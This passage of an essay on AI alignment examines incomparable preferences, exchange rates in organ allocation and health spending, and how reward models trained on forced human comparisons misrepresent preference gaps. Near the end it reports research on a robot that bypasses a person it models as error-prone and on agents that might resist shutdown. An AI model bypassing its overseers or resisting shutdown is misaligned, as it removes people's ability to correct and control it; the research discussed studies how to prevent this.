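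Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, objects that AI treats values like lengths or weights, even though no common unit measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn. This is the weakest part of Chang's case, because a reward can represent preferences between things that have no common unit. Chang's better objection is that a reward assumes there is already a fact about how much financial security matters compared with satisfying work, whereas Chang thinks people partly settle this by choosing.

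Wang points out that experts could all be certain which values matter and how to combine them, and still agree that no single set of precise weights is correct. In practice, engineers set a self-driving car's weights on safety, comfort and progress by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

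### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* relies on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One, the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better.

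A simpler theorem by Arrhenius shows how the conflict arises. It starts from the assumption that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.

1. Make everyone slightly happier, and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This shouldn't make things worse.
2. Level everyone's welfare to just above that of the people added. If there are enough of them, the result should be at least as good.
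3. Make everyone slightly happier again. This is an improvement.

The last population should therefore be better than the first. But its members' lives are still barely worth living, so the opening assumption implies that the first population is at least as good. No complete and transitive ranking is consistent with all four judgements.

Eckersley argues that an exchange rate between the objectives behind these judgements, such as total and average wellbeing, could seem reasonable today but become absurd if the population grew. Suppose a planner makes the two objectives count equally for today's eight billion people by multiplying average wellbeing by eight billion and adding it to the total. A new technology then allows a choice between eight billion people with a wellbeing of 10 and 800 billion with a wellbeing of 1. The smaller population scores 80 billion on each objective. The larger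 one scores 800 billion for its total and 8 billion for its average, so it wins easily and the average hardly affects the result.

Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible to build a machine that gives up one of the judgements, since people disagree so much about which one to give up. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help if the result still ranks every pair of options. Eckersley therefore proposes leaving gaps in the ranking, or giving each comparison a probability.

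At least two comparisons in the cycle must be gaps, because if only one were, transitivity would still rank that pair, and in the wrong direction. If we use probabilities instead, every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so at least one judgement must have a 25 percent or greater chance of being wrong. Eckersley admits that an agent torn between two options has no ideal way to act.

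The theorems are a good reason to leave some options unranked, but they don't show that a fixed exchange rate is worse than judging case by case. A person who compares the populations two at a time and follows all four judgements will end up with preferences that form a cycle. Eckersley accepts that human supervisors making a series of pairwise choices will run into the same conflicts.

### Two regions and a million pounds

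The strongest defence of a fixed rate is that judging each case separately can waste lives. Suppose a health ministry is considering two programmes that cost £1 million each. One would save two lives in the north, and the other would save one life in the south. The ministry has no exact value for a life, but accepts any figure from £400,000 to £1.2 million. At the bottom of that range neither programme is worth its cost, and at the top both are. So neither programme can be ranked against keeping the money, and the ministry may fund or refuse each one.

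If the ministry judges each case alone, it may refuse the north on Monday and fund the south on Tuesday. It will then have spent £1 million to save one life when the same money could have saved two. A fixed value for a life prevents this:

| Value of a life | North | South | Lives saved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below £500,000 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | £0 |
| £500,000 to £1 million | Fund | Refuse | 2 | £1 million |
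| Above £1 million | Fund | Fund | 3 | £2 million |

No single value of a life justifies both decisions, because funding the south makes sense only if a life is worth at least £1 million and refusing the north only if it is worth at most £500,000. As in the money pump, choices that are each permissible on their own together produce a loss. Goodman calls inconsistency "a mark of agency", which may be true of someone who changes careers, but here it leads to an avoidable death.

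*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces this kind of tradeoff with an experiment from 2000, in which people considered whether a hospital administrator should spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old. Governments already use shared rates for such decisions. Eckersley mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and the British health service's value for a quality-adjusted year of life.

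The charity evaluator GiveWell argues that anyone who gives to one charity over another is implicitly using moral weights, and that stating the weights lets donors replace them with their own. That is a good reason to state them. But a single choice implies at most a limit on the weights. An official who funds the north may think a life is worth at least £500,000 without having an exact figure in mind, and one who funds only the south can't be applying any consistent value.

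### Every efficient plan has an exchange rate

The defence seems stronger if the ministry can also fund part of a programme, so that half the money for the north saves one life. The set of possible outcomes is then *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. When the set is convex, every Pareto-efficient plan provably maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

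A graph shows why, with lives saved along the bottom and money kept up the side. Any outcome above and to the right of an efficient plan would beat it on both objectives, so no possible outcome lies there. The possible outcomes and these better outcomes therefore form two separate regions. Both are convex, so a straight line through the plan's point can separate them.

This line can't slope upwards, because it would cut through the better outcomes. Its slope gives an exchange rate between lives and money. No possible outcome lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum at that rate. If the line is horizontal or vertical, one objective has a weight of zero. With three or more objectives, a flat surface replaces the line.

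For example, funding only the north is best at any value of a life between £500,000 and £1 million. Funding half the northern programme is best only at exactly £500,000, where it ties with funding all or none of it. Funding only the south is not efficient, and no positive value of a life makes it best.

Convexity matters here. Without mixing, weighted sums can miss an efficient option, as they missed (4, 4) in the earlier example.

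When plans can be mixed, then, a critic of exchange rates can't name an efficient plan that could not be chosen using any rate. But the result starts with a plan and finds a rate that fits it. It doesn't show that anyone used that rate to choose the plan, or should have. Such a rate also exists for every efficient plan, including plans that lead to very different numbers of deaths.

### Planning the cases together

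The example of the two regions gives the ministry a reason to adopt some shared value for a life, but no reason to adopt a particular one. Values of £450,000, £700,000 and £1.1 million are all within the range the ministry accepts, and all prevent the waste. But they lead to saving no lives, two lives and three lives respectively.

The ministry can also prevent the waste without fixing a value. It can list the four possible plans: fund neither programme, only the north, only the south, or both. Funding only the south is worse than funding only the north at every value the ministry accepts, so it rules out funding only the south. The other three plans are unranked, and it may choose any of them. If the cases arrive one at a time and the ministry refuses the north, it can remember that decision and refuse the south because of it.

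A shared rate still has a practical advantage when many people make the decisions. Suppose a different official handles each region, and the two must decide at the same time without speaking. Neither can plan for both regions or know what the other has refused, but if they use the same value for a life, they won't fund only the south. The same is true of many copies of a machine working separately, unless they share a plan or a record of past decisions.

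The defence is much weaker for the client choosing between two careers. She is making only one choice, so there is no other case for it to be inconsistent with. An engineer who wants to justify settling her choice with a salary weight of 0.55 needs some other reason.

The example also assumes that only the number of lives matters. Funding only the south saves someone there who would otherwise have died. If the ministry also cares about giving both regions a fair share, and the south has had less than its share in the past, that plan may not be worse.

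### How the United States allocates livers and lungs

Allocating organs raises the same conflict between saving lives and treating regions equally. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients more equal access wherever they live, but it takes longer and costs more, and the organ may suffer on the way. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven kinds of allocation scheme using American patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011. In one of them, a small group of the most urgent patients comes first, and the computer ranks everyone else in the country by

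score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

The number λ is an exchange rate between urgency and distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 nautical miles away, while another has an urgency of 28 and is at the donor's hospital. If λ is 0.01, the distant patient scores 30 and gets the first offer. If λ is 0.02, the distant patient scores 25 and the nearby patient comes first.

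Bertsimas and colleagues ran each version of each scheme 20 times and recorded deaths, transport distances and differences in access between regions. They plotted the results as tradeoff curves, which show the efficient versions. As Wang explains, they left the choice among these to policymakers. The chosen version ranks patients as rigidly as any scalar reward. But policymakers can compare whole policies by their results, much as the ministry compared its four plans, and reject the inefficient ones without first agreeing how many miles of transport a life is worth.

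A later project by much of the same group shows how a committee can then choose the weights. Since 9 March 2023, the United States has ranked candidates for lungs from deceased donors by a single weighted score. It gives 25 percent each to survival without a transplant and survival after one, 20 percent to being a child, 15 percent to being biologically hard to match, 10 percent to the efficiency of placing the organ, which depends on distance, and 5 percent to having been a living donor. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues argue that policymakers have little intuition about such weights and should debate target outcomes instead.

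They simulated 10,000 random sets of weights and trained models to predict the results, so that the committee could explore the tradeoffs quickly. Lowering the weight on efficient placement meant that lungs traveled farther and fewer people died on the waiting list, but the gains shrank once the weight fell below about 10 percent. The committee set the weight at 10 percent.

Diminishing returns don't settle the question by themselves. Someone who thinks that preventing a death is worth almost any amount of transport would choose a lower weight. But a sharp bend in the curve makes the exact exchange rate less important. In the two regions, people who value a life at £600,000 and £900,000 can agree to fund only the north. A sharp enough bend would let committee members with different rates agree on a policy in the same way.

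Agreeing on weights for livers has taken longer. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*, from OPTN, the network that oversees American transplants, invited the public to help rank the factors in a new liver score. Minutes show that members of OPTN's liver committee were still drafting weights in May 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

### Which kind of arbitrariness?

Scalar rewards are accused of being arbitrary because they can select an option that the reasons don't favour over the alternative. Judging case by case has the same problem. If funding the northern programme and keeping the money can't be ranked, an official who decides on the day has no more reason to fund the programme than a machine with a fixed rate has. The exception would be if, as Chang believes, the official can create a reason by committing to the programme.

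Adopting a shared rate can itself create a reason to follow it, just as the two friends' agreement on a café gave them a reason to go there. Once the ministry adopts £700,000, each official should apply it, because departing from it could mean that fewer lives are saved.

Defenders of a fixed rate are more concerned about treating like cases differently, which a shared rate prevents.

Either method can let something irrelevant decide the outcome, such as the order of an official's files or a machine's default weight. The older American rules for allocating organs grouped patients by fixed geographic boundaries, so a patient's chances could depend heavily on which side of a line the hospital was on. The lung score removed those boundaries, and its weights came from simulations, a committee and public consultation. But a patient who misses out on a lung because distance counts for 10 percent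 instead of 12 can still ask why 10 is better.

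## What happens to unranked options when a reward model is trained on human comparisons?

The committee that gave distance 10 percent of the lung score knew it was setting an exchange rate. Developers of language models often don't set one by hand. They ask people which of two outputs is better, then train a *reward model* to give outputs scores that fit their answers. The scores still imply exchange rates, and some of those answers were about pairs that people couldn't rank.

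### From comparisons to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Developers then train the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

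probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Developers then train a *policy*, the language model that people will use, to produce outputs with high scores.

Suppose annotators who share the client's preferences compare career A, career B, and A with its salary score raised to 11, two at a time. They compare each pair 100 times and must always choose one option. They can't rank B against either version of A, so they choose at random in those comparisons. They prefer the better-paid A to the original, but choose the original by mistake 5 percent of the time.

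| Pair | Recorded choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid A against A | 95:5 | 79:21 |
| Better-paid A against B | 50:50 | 66:34 |
| B against A | 50:50 | 66:34 |

No set of scores can match all the recorded choices, because if both versions of A had the same score as B, they would have the same score as each other. The best fit puts the better-paid A about 0.66 above B, and B about 0.66 above the original A. We can check this because the best fit always predicts the correct total number of wins for each option. The better-paid A won 95 comparisons against the original A and 50 against B, for a total of 145. The fit predicts 79 and 66, which also add up to 145.

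The reward model therefore understates how much people like the raise, and predicts that two-thirds of them will choose the better-paid A over B, although they actually split evenly. It also ranks B above the original A, only because A kept losing to its better-paid version. If the developers had instead included a worse-paid version of A, and the answers had followed the same pattern, A would have scored 0.66 higher than B. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other careers happen to be in the dataset.

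The size of the error depends on how often each pair appears. If nearly all the comparisons were between the two versions of A, the predicted split between the better-paid A and B would approach 81:19.

Training the policy can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often it recommends each option. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that developers usually train the policy to earn a high expected score while staying close to an earlier model. A constant λ sets the penalty for moving away from that model. The best policy for this objective multiplies each output's earlier probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.1, a policy that began by recommending A and B equally often would end up recommending B more than 700 times as often as A.

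An engineer with a hundred answers for each pair could easily notice that the scores don't fit, but couldn't tell with only one answer per pair.

### What one recorded choice can mean

As with the client's two jobs, one recorded choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference or picked arbitrarily. Wang points to a third possibility, that the person deliberated until they formed a preference. The dataset entry is the same in all three cases. In the third case, the entry is accurate, but someone with the same values could just as reasonably have formed the opposite preference.

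Disagreement between people can also produce the choices in the table. Suppose no annotator has a preference gap, but half of them put a weight of 0.4 on salary and the other half put a weight of 0.6 on it. The first group prefers B to both versions of A, the second prefers both versions of A to B, and everyone prefers A with the raise to A without it. If annotators again slip 5 percent of the time when comparing the two versions of A, the totals match the table. Pooled answers can therefore pass the small improvement test even if every individual has a complete ranking.

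In a large group, majority preferences can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. As with the three voters and their policies, a cycle is not evidence that anyone's own ranking has gaps.

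Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations. Two additions to the data can help: asking the same person again, and letting people decline to choose. Here are three extreme ways to get a 50:50 split:

| Explanation | How often a person reverses her answer when asked again | How often she declines to choose, if allowed |
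|---|---|---|
| Everyone's answer varies at random | Half the time | Never |
| People belong to two settled camps | Never | Never |
| Nobody has a preference to report | Half the time | Always |

In Saravanan and colleagues' model, lasting disagreement between people equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself. They tested this on synthetic data, where an algorithm had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, tailor its behaviour to different people, or ask more questions. With forced choices alone, it did little better than chance. It chose reliably only when people answered the same question more than once and could decline to choose.

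The model treats ties, refusals and preference gaps alike, so it can't distinguish the client's gap from indifference. It also assumes that someone with no preference makes a new choice each time. People may instead remember an arbitrary answer and repeat it, which would look like a settled preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of comparisons, on a scale that also offered "about the same". The study tested models only on pairs that people had called "much better", because their "slightly better" answers were too inconsistent. This makes the model test less noisy, but it may also exclude many of the pairs that people found hard to rank.

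### When a rational person looks careless

A machine built on the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options may treat the effects of a gap in that ranking as human error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone with two utility functions, such as one for salary and one for working environment. When forced to choose, she combines them using a weight that varies slightly from one question to the next.

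They prove that the client looks like someone with a fixed weight who makes mistakes to a machine that assumes a single utility function. The apparent mistakes are larger when the two objectives conflict more. Suppose the client's salary weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a weight of 0.5, a new version of A with a salary score of 11 leads both B and the original A by half a point. She will choose the new version over B about 82 percent of the time, but over the original A practically every time. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it gives the same probability to any two pairs with the same difference in score.

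Benavoli and colleagues are concerned about what a robot does when it models a person as making mistakes. In their game, a robot whose only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she allows or stops it. If the robot knows her preferences and she never makes mistakes, deferring is as good as its best alternative. If it is certain of her preferences but models her as making mistakes, deferring is never its best choice. Forced comparisons can make a person who has reasoned well appear to make mistakes, and so lead the robot to bypass her.

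They then let her report that she can't compare two options, and have the robot keep both utility functions. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, even if the robot is certain of what she wants. But if the robot can't rank deferring against acting alone, the result allows it to defer without requiring it to.

Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. Their proof shows how forced choices could cause harm, but not how often they do. The harm also requires a robot that is certain what people want, which they advise against building. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Each simulated person had one utility function, so the games tested the effect of the robot's uncertainty, not of gaps in people's preferences.

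### Who sets the exchange rate?

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each comparison as an act of interpretation, in which the annotator works out what the principles mean for the case and which should take priority when they conflict.

Buyl and colleagues measured how much discretion annotators had in two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses and each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged either that one response followed the principle better or that neither did. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either response.

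When the principles agreed on the better response, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the other dataset's general comparisons. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary because the annotators went against the principles, whereas a choice between unranked options is arbitrary because the reasons don't settle it. Some annotators may also have read a principle differently from GPT-4o or cared about something that wasn't on the list.

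Conflicts between principles seem more relevant to hard choices, but Wang objects that people can often rank two options even when principles conflict over them. Conflicts do show where annotators have to decide how much one principle counts against another. In Anthropic's data, no principle won all of its conflicts or lost all of them.

The final model may also trade principles off differently from the annotators. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by the priority that people and models gave them. In Anthropic's data, two reward models trained on the human choices ordered 14 and 21 percent of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Two small language models trained with those reward models differed from the annotators on 71 and 44 percent of pairs, slightly more than before that training. The language models were asked which of two responses was better, so their figures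 may not reflect what they write themselves.

Developers have combined criteria in several ways. Anthropic said that it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so each worker decided how to weigh the two. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset labels helpfulness, safety and overall preference separately. The priorities implied by its overall preference labels were somewhat closer to those implied by the helpfulness labels than to those implied by the safety labels.

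In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model makes the comparisons by following written principles. According to a description that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model uses one of the principles for each comparison of two outputs. If two principles conflict over a pair and each is used half the time, the answers will split evenly, much as they do when people pick at random. Each principle is then weighted by how often it is used.

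Wang also cites DeepSeek's 2025 account of how it balanced its R1 model's performance against alignment goals. In Wang's view, both DeepSeek's method and Constitutional AI settle the tradeoffs during training by building them into a single reward.

### Letting people decline to choose

Letting annotators declare a tie seems an obvious remedy. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967 and 1970, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies these extensions to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both extensions make a tie most likely when the two options' scores are close. In the 1967 version, by Rao and Kupper, an option wins more than half the time only if its score leads by more than a fixed threshold.

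This works for someone who can't detect small differences, but not for the client. She prefers each version of A to the last as its salary score rises from 9 to 10, 11 and 12, but she can't rank any of them against B. For each version to beat the last more than half the time, the reward model must score it more than one threshold higher. The versions at 9 and 12 must therefore be more than three thresholds apart. But if neither version usually wins or loses against B, both must be within one threshold of B, and so at most two thresholds apart. If annotators record the pairs she can't rank as ties, no set of scores can fit her answers.

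Until recently, researchers had little human data even on ordinary ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had none and explained that collecting it was expensive and slow. Some later projects give annotators more options, though usually for other purposes. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons, annotators must state a preference unless both responses have serious faults, in which case they may say that neither is valid. An evaluation in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". None of these options was designed for someone who thinks both responses are good and can't rank them.

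In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so in at least two of the three choices. People can hesitate for reasons other than being unable to rank the options, so these aren't counts of preference gaps.

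Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict by adding up the weighted reasons on each side. If the two totals are small, the person is indifferent, because little is at stake. If they are large but differ by only a small fraction of their sum, she is conflicted.

Suppose the client puts equal weight on salary and environment. The reasons for A and for B each come to 2.5, so she is conflicted. If we set the fraction at one-fifth, she stays conflicted while A's salary score is between about 8.3 and 12.5. The careers are unranked over the same range if she instead accepts any salary weight from 0.4 to 0.6. In this example, a single weight with a margin for conflict works as well as a range of weights.

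They also simulated what happens when a person has to answer anyway. She might toss a coin, go by the feature she cares about most, or favour the candidate most like herself. The resulting errors in the learned weights were 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. The learned rule's choices lost only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the value at stake on average, but 17 to 39 percent in the worst cases. Favouring the candidate most like herself did the most damage.

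Letting the simulated person report indecision made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 when she was forced to choose every time and answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the learner discarded her indecisive answers. Being torn implies that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced, which narrows down the possible weights. Separating conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning.

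Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision just to avoid the effort of deciding. Their method also uses these reports to learn only one weight for each feature, and the resulting rule always chooses the candidate with the highest weighted total, even when the person would be undecided.

Wang doubts that developers could simply add an "incommensurable" option beside "equal". Most people don't use the concept, and telling incommensurability from a tie or from uncertainty takes careful thought. Asking only trained experts would make the answers less representative of the public. This is a good objection to adding that option, but the client doesn't need to know the word. It may be enough for her to decline to choose between A and B, and decline again after A's pay goes up.

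### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. They also argue that a reward function can't represent preferences that leave some options unranked. They think learning a reward is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Some of their alternatives keep preferences but represent them with several utilities or a range of numerical values.

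Their main proposal is to align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as being a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a preference ordering doesn't show whether someone who puts career before relationships is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They want machines to use structured descriptions of values that include the reasons behind them, though they concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

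Wang agrees that preference data are unreliable when choices are hard, but expects developers to keep using them because they are plentiful. Alternatives that rely more on experts may also be less democratic. Wang adds that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat unranked options as a case of bounded rationality. That description seems unfair to them, because they list incomplete preferences separately from the limits of human reasoning.

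Wang's stronger reply is that standards for a role can leave options unranked too. A good career adviser should care about both the client's income and her working conditions, but that doesn't settle whether to recommend career A or B. The standard might still require the adviser, in such cases, to tell the client that neither career is better for her instead of recommending one. Developers would then need people to judge which responses meet that standard, and those judgements could also leave some cases unsettled.

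## Can a machine tell an unranked pair from a tie?

A machine advising the client must recognise when neither career is better before it can tell her so. It must also distinguish a preference gap from a tie, since a small raise should settle a tie but may not resolve a preference gap. Wang calls this the identification problem and argues that current AI agents cannot solve it, because engineers design them to find the best option by some measure. Such an agent can find that one option is best or that several are equally good, but not that two are unranked.

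Wang cares about this partly because of trust. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the Free French, we would think there was something wrong with him, and people may be similarly wary of a machine that never finds a choice hard. Wang admits that nobody has demanded this of ordinary software, but AI agents often have more general tasks and less supervision. The client also has a more direct reason to care, because a machine that can't detect her gap will tell her either that one career is better for her or that the two are equal, and neither is true.

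### Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and entropy

A weighted sum always returns a ranking or a tie, such as the tie between careers A and B at a salary weight of 0.5. An agent can avoid weights by listing every Pareto-efficient option, a list that engineers call the *Pareto front*. Both careers are on it, because A pays more and B has the better environment. But the front also includes pairs that anyone could rank. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where each option does better on one objective. The front can also include equally good options. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and neither bundle has more of both fruits.

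The client prefers A to B once A's salary score passes 12.5. B would stay on the front even if A's score rose to 1,000, because B's environment would still be better. Using the front amounts to accepting every salary weight from 0 to 1, including 0, at which pay doesn't matter.

When an agent chooses at random, *entropy* measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across its options. For two options, it is 1 bit when the split is 50:50 and about 0.47 bits when it is 90:10. Wang argues that high entropy need not mark a hard choice, because it can equally come from ignorance or from a tie.

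That is true of a single measurement, but measuring again after slightly improving one option gives more information. Suppose a trained policy follows the earlier formula with λ set to 0.1, and recommends A and B equally often because both score 7.5. If raising A's salary score to 11 makes the policy recommend A more than 99 percent of the time, the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.06, so the policy was treating the careers as tied. Entropy that stayed near 1 bit would have been some evidence of a gap, although a policy that ignored salary would have produced the same result.

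### Reward functions that must agree

Wang's proposed remedy builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible preferences. They compare a person who is torn to a jury in which each juror holds one of the permissible rankings. Wang suggests giving a machine several reward functions with slightly different weights, and having it report a preference only when all of them rank the same option higher. This is the client's rule for comparing careers, with one function for each weight. The machine reports a preference if one option scores higher on every function, a tie if the two options score equally on every function, and a gap otherwise.

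The table compares this procedure, run with salary weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with the two older methods.

| Pair | Weighted sum at 0.5 | Pareto front | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Tie | Keeps both | Unranked |
| A with salary 11, and B | Prefers A | Keeps both | Unranked |
| A with salary 13, and B | Prefers A | Keeps both | Prefers A |
| A with salary 11, and A | Prefers the raise | Keeps only the raise | Prefers the raise |
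| A, and a job with the same scores | Tie | Keeps both | Tie |

The unanimity procedure passes the small improvement test. It ranks A with a salary score of 11 above the original A, but can't rank either of them against B. If the raise is large enough, it ranks A above B.

The machine is worse at recognising ties. Two careers that score the same overall at two different weights must have the same salary score and the same environment score, so the machine can never report a tie between careers that differ on either. Suppose one job scores 10.01 on salary and 5 on environment, and another scores 10 and 5.01. Most people would call them equal, but the machine reports them as unranked, because the first leads by 0.002 at a salary weight of 0.6 and trails by 0.002 at 0.4.

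The small improvement test can still distinguish this pair from A and B. Adding another hundredth of a point to the first job's salary score puts it ahead at every weight, whereas A would need more than two and a half points. The machine could therefore report how large an improvement each pair needs and let the client decide which improvements are too small to matter.

Wang offers the remedy as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and use more resources than a single reward. The extra computation is trivial for the two careers, where the functions for 0.4 and 0.6 are enough, but it could be substantial if each function were a separately trained reward model. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) had already reviewed techniques for modelling gaps. Wang's claim that current agents can't identify gaps is therefore best read as a claim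 about agents that optimise, and Wang agrees that the problem may be solvable.

### Who sets the range?

The engineer no longer has to choose between weights of 0.45 and 0.55, but now has to set the limits of the range. When A's salary score is 13, the machine ranks A above B if the lower limit is 0.4, but reports the pair as unranked if the lower limit is 0.38. Nothing about the careers explains the difference, so the complaint about the engineer's default weight seems to apply to the limits too.

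The complaint is weaker here because a misplaced limit matters less. Engineers who choose weights of 0.45 and 0.55 recommend opposite careers, whereas engineers who choose ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.38 to 0.6 can disagree about whether there is a preference, but never about its direction. This holds for any two overlapping ranges, because at a weight they share, at most one career can score higher than the other.

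The client can also supply the limits herself. An interviewer could vary A's salary score and work out her weights from the two scores at which she stops being undecided. Her answers will probably change by a few tenths of a point from day to day, so the limits will be imprecise. The engineer could add a margin, but the margin would need limits too. A self-driving car has no single client to ask, so somebody would have to decide whose range counts.

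A careless choice of reward functions can also shrink the range. Suppose the engineer draws two weights at random from between 0.4 and 0.6 and gets 0.45 and 0.55. At a salary score of 12, the machine will then report a preference for A that the client doesn't have. To match the client's preferences, the functions have to include the most extreme weights she accepts.

### Disagreement that more evidence would remove

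Machine learning already uses groups of models, called *ensembles*, but usually to improve an estimate by taking a vote. If the reward functions with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 were combined by vote, the better-paid A would beat B two to one, and the machine would report a preference that the client doesn't have.

Wang also distinguishes the proposal from *robust optimisation*, which looks for an option that performs acceptably even if the designer is mistaken about the weights. Its most familiar form chooses the option whose worst score is highest. That would again be the better-paid A, whose lowest score is 7.4, compared with 7 for B. Wang adds that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights, while the unanimity procedure uses a set of separate weights. This makes no difference for the client, since only the two ends of her range matter.

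What the range represents matters more. Robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown to the designer, so better evidence should narrow the range. If the client finds every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable, better evidence shouldn't narrow it. An engineer who trains several reward models on the same comparisons can't assume that their disagreements reflect a gap in the ranking. The models may differ only because they started from different random settings or because there was too little data.

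### Do language models recognise gaps?

Wang's argument about optimisers applies less neatly to language models, because they can consider several objectives and say that a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of a decision-maker and isn't weighing objectives of its own, since it doesn't want seafood or sunshine. But a travel agent who isn't going on the holiday can still notice that a customer is torn.

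Wang also argues that no study has shown language models distinguishing unranked options from ties and uncertain cases. Researchers who test whether the models choose rationally have generally assumed that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Those who study moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which are not the same as gaps in a ranking.

The closest recent test supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models from 2025 someone else's preferences and asked questions about them. The preferences determined the answers to some questions but not others. For example, if the preferences are only that *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, they imply that *a* is better than *c* but not how *a* compares with *d*.

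Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a ranking when no chain of comparisons connected the two items, or rejected the preferences as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and declared items incomparable when a longer chain would have ranked them. Counting how often a model calls items incomparable would therefore be misleading, because a model that stops searching too early on pairs with a ranking can still score well on pairs without one.

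Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models to compare bundles of items, given only a ranking of the single items. When neither bundle beat the other item by item, all four models almost always chose the bundle that contained the best single item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. Adding the multiple-choice option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini detect unanswerable questions about chains, but led Claude to choose that option even when the question could be answered.

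These tests concern gaps in the information given to a model, and the multiple-choice answer describes ignorance. A client who knows everything about both careers and still can't rank them poses a different problem. Newer models may also do better. A direct test would describe the two careers and the client's values, ask the model to compare the careers many times in both orders, and then repeat the questions with slightly higher pay for A.

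### Training an agent to have a gap

Other researchers have deliberately tried to give agents preference gaps, because they worry that a future AI agent might resist being shut down to keep pursuing its goals. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but the theorems assume complete preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore train agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (everything an agent does and encounters until it is shut down) of the same length.

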